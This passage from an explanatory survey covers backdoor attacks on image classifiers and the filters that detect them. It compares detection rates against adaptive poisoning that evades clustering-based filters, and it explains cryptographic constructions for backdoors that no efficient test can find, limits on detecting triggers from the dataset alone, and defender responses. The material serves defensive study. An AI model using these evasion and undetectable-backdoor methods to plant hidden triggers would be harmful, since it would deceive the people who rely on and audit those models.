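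Two explanations could account for why a network represents poisoned images differently from clean images with the same label. The first is that the network learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because that signal has to outweigh everything else in the picture. The second is that it learns a separate rule for poisoned images, based on the trigger alone.

The attack counters both effects with extra images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. A network that relied on the trigger alone would get these images wrong, so it has to use the rest of the picture too. The attacker also uses weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data, which scatters the poisoned images. When he uses the backdoor later, he applies the full trigger, which makes up for the weaker link the network has learned.

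Yang and colleagues ran nine filters on the version of this attack that blends a pattern into the picture. They also tested an ordinary blended trigger, which gives a rough measure of what the adaptation achieved. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the data. The table shows the share of poisoned images that seven of the filters found:

| Filter | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
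|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 96.4% | wrong class | 99.6% | wrong class |
| Beatrix | 96.2% | 40.8% | 76.8% | 13.6% |
| FLARE | 97.8% | 1.0% | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 98.6% |
| SPECTRE | 99.8% | 83.4% | 20.2% | 17.2% |
| AGPD | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| SCR | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.8% |

(SCAn separates what an image's representation owes to its class from ordinary variation, Beatrix looks for unusual statistics in the activations, and AGPD uses the gradients of the activations. "Wrong class" means that SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class.)

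The other two filters, PSBD and SAM-Beatrix, lost between 1 and 17 percentage points. SPECTRE had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

The adaptation had few drawbacks for the attacker. Yang and colleagues included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the backdoor still worked well. The main drawback was that the attacker had to add as many correctly labelled images with the trigger as falsely labelled ones, 500 of each on CIFAR-10.

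The adaptive attack's effect varied between datasets, so a defender who had tested a filter on one dataset would not know how it would do on another. Confusion Training went from finding all the poison to finding none on CIFAR-10, but hardly changed on CIFAR-100. AGPD withstood the attack on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet it still found 97.7% of the adaptive poison, but it also flagged a third of the clean images.

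The researchers who introduced SCAn also designed TaCT, an attack that triggers only on pictures from chosen classes and adds correctly labelled images to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean data. According to Qi and colleagues, the same researchers showed that an improved cluster analysis could still separate the poison perfectly. But when Yang and colleagues tested SCAn on TaCT, with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned, it did not identify the poisoned class on any of the three datasets.

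Hou and colleagues report a much better result for FLARE. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the version of Qi's attack that uses patches, with 10% of the data poisoned. FLARE found 92.10% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. The difference between this 92% detection rate and the other paper's 1% could come from the trigger, the poisoning rate or the way each team set up the attack, but there isn't enough evidence in the two papers to tell which.

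Even detecting 92% of poisoned images may not be enough. If 5,000 images are poisoned, FLARE misses about 395 of them, and in experiments by Wang, Tian and colleagues, 100 falsely labelled images were enough to create a working single-target backdoor. Some of the missed images may have correct labels, which would make them less dangerous. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the backdoor worked after retraining on the filtered data.

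The near-perfect detection reported at poisoning rates from 2% to 10% covers five attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted patches. But the attacker in that test does not adapt. The lowest rate tested is also more than twelve times the 0.16% that was enough for a universal backdoor on ImageNet-1K.

Hou and colleagues overstate the test with Qi's attack when they call it a "worst-case scenario", because Qi and colleagues designed the attack against filters that cluster latent representations in general. An attack designed for FLARE would also have to deal with the evidence FLARE gathers from every layer, or exploit its rule that the more stable cluster is the poisoned one. Yang and colleagues did design an attack specifically against SCR, but they report it in an appendix, and the figures in the table do not include it.

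An attack tailored to hide one kind of evidence may not evade a defence that relies on another. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 44 models backdoored with the patch version of Qi's attack, and it flagged all of them. MM-BD flagged only 5, but it also missed many models with ordinary patches in the same benchmark, so the attack's adaptation may not explain MM-BD's low detection rate.

No test discussed here applies Qi's method to a universal backdoor, but there are reasons to expect a mixed result. Coded triggers already vary from class to class, which should scatter the poisoned images without further effort, and an all-to-all attack already requires the network to use both the trigger and the picture's content. Adding correctly labelled images that carry the trigger could weaken a universal attack more than other attacks, because the network may have only two poisoned images per class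 to learn the trigger from. Two more images with the same trigger but other labels would contradict them. The links between classes might compensate for this, or might spread the contradiction to every class.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Attackers and defenders could keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a company that trains a model for a client can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, ending this cycle in the attacker's favour.

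The first construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to a classifier. If certain fine details of the input contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

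To notice any difference, a tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to find an input with a valid signature, which means forging one without the key. If forgery is infeasible, as most of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient test of this kind can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs cannot make new ones.

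This result does not cover a defender who can read the weights, because she might notice the check added to the network. The second construction hides the backdoor even from her, but only in a much simpler kind of model. Its first layer has random weights that stay fixed, and an honest algorithm trains the rest on clean data. The attacker changes only how the random weights are drawn, using a slightly different distribution with a secret structure. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, so the defender can inspect every weight and every training image without finding the backdoor.

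Neither proof depends on the attacker having a single target. In a classifier with many classes, a hidden check could return whichever class the attacker asks for, so such universal backdoors should be possible too. But in the universal attacks on ImageNet-1K, the attacker only contributes images, while both proofs require an attacker who builds the model or chooses its random numbers. Nobody has proved that a ResNet trained normally on poisoned photographs can hide its backdoor from every efficient test.

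The result also concerns detection, and a defender may be able to disable a backdoor she cannot find. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input before classifying it, which limits how much a very small change to the input can affect the classification. Further training is less reliable, because they also show how to make a backdoor that survives it.

### When a trigger is just another feature

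Khaddaj and colleagues identify a different limit, which applies to a defender who has only the training set. It does not involve cryptography or computing power.

Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of cats wearing red collars, all labelled "cat", and a network trained on it tends to classify anything with a red collar as a cat. The photographs may be there because many owners buy red collars, or because an attacker added them to make a red collar act as a trigger. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the dataset must give the same result for both and will be wrong about one of them.

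False labels do not always reveal an attack, because ordinary datasets also contain labelling errors. A group of mislabelled pictures with a common mark could come from an attacker or from a careless supplier whose camera leaves that mark. The defender can tell these cases apart only by assuming something about how attacks differ from ordinary data.

The filters do this implicitly, for instance by assuming that poisoned images form a compact cluster. Khaddaj and colleagues state their own assumption explicitly. Let $g_\varphi(k)$ be a model's average confidence in the labels of pictures with a feature $\varphi$, when $k$ of its training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

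$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

If a twenty-first image with a trigger raises the average confidence from 0.60 to 0.64, the trigger's strength at $k=20$ is 0.04. If a twenty-first image with a red collar raises it only from 0.60 to 0.61, the collar's strength is 0.01. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and their method searches for the images that share it.

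An adaptive attacker would try to make this assumption false, and universal backdoors already make it less likely to hold because each complete trigger is so rare. Two nearly identical photographs of the same bird also share a feature, and training on one probably helps a network recognise the other at least as much as a shared trigger would. The individual squares of a coded patch appear far more often than the complete trigger, but each is compatible with about half of the thousand classes, so one square is only weak evidence for any single label.

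A defender can still distinguish a planted feature from a natural one if she has information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each picture or images from a source the attacker could not reach. She can also decide that a feature's origin does not matter. A classifier that treats every red collar as proof of a cat is unreliable, so she may want to remove that rule whether or not an attacker planted it.

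### How defenders can respond

In many of these tests, the side that moves last has the advantage. The attack on the litmus patterns succeeded because the detector was fixed before the attacker trained the model. A defender can reverse the order by keeping the detector secret or by training a new one after receiving the model.

Xu and colleagues built this idea into a version of their detector MNTD. Once the attacker can no longer change his model, the defender sets parts of the detector at random and trains the rest to fit them. They report that the detector stayed robust against attackers who knew the method but not the random values. Those attackers used single-target backdoors, so the result does not show that the randomness would help against a thousand triggers.

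A defence is hard to keep secret if the attacker can test models against it repeatedly. If a website that scans uploaded models reports each result immediately, an attacker can keep uploading new versions until one passes, much as a TrojAI team could tune its detector by resubmitting it.

Combining tests forces the attacker to evade all of them at once. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, AGPD found none of the poison from LC, an attack that keeps correct labels, but FLARE found all of it. On Qi's adaptive blend, FLARE found 1% of the poison and AGPD found 97%. A defender who deleted every image flagged by either filter would have caught at least 97% of the poison in both cases.

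The defender would also have deleted about 16% of the clean images in the first case and 10% in the second. Almost all these false alarms come from the filter that failed, so a combined defence can keep the false alarms of its weakest filter. An attacker who knows about both filters could also try to evade both. This might be harder than evading either one alone, but the papers discussed here do not measure it.

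Trusted data gives the defender a reference that the attacker cannot change. SCR's clean reference images probably help explain why Qi's attack hardly affected it. But SCAn, Beatrix and Confusion Training each failed on at least one dataset, even though they had as many clean images per class as SCR.

A defender blocks the most attacks by training the model herself. Nobody else can then penalise it for failing a litmus test, give it a borrowed last layer or match its latent representations. She also draws her own random numbers, which blocks the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues. But she must pay for training, which many people download a model to avoid.

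The defender can also choose a network that the attacker did not expect, but this protection is limited, because a vision transformer resisted IU only while the poisoning rate was low. Training her own model therefore still leaves her exposed to an attacker who only contributes training images, which is all the access that the universal attacks on ImageNet-1K require.
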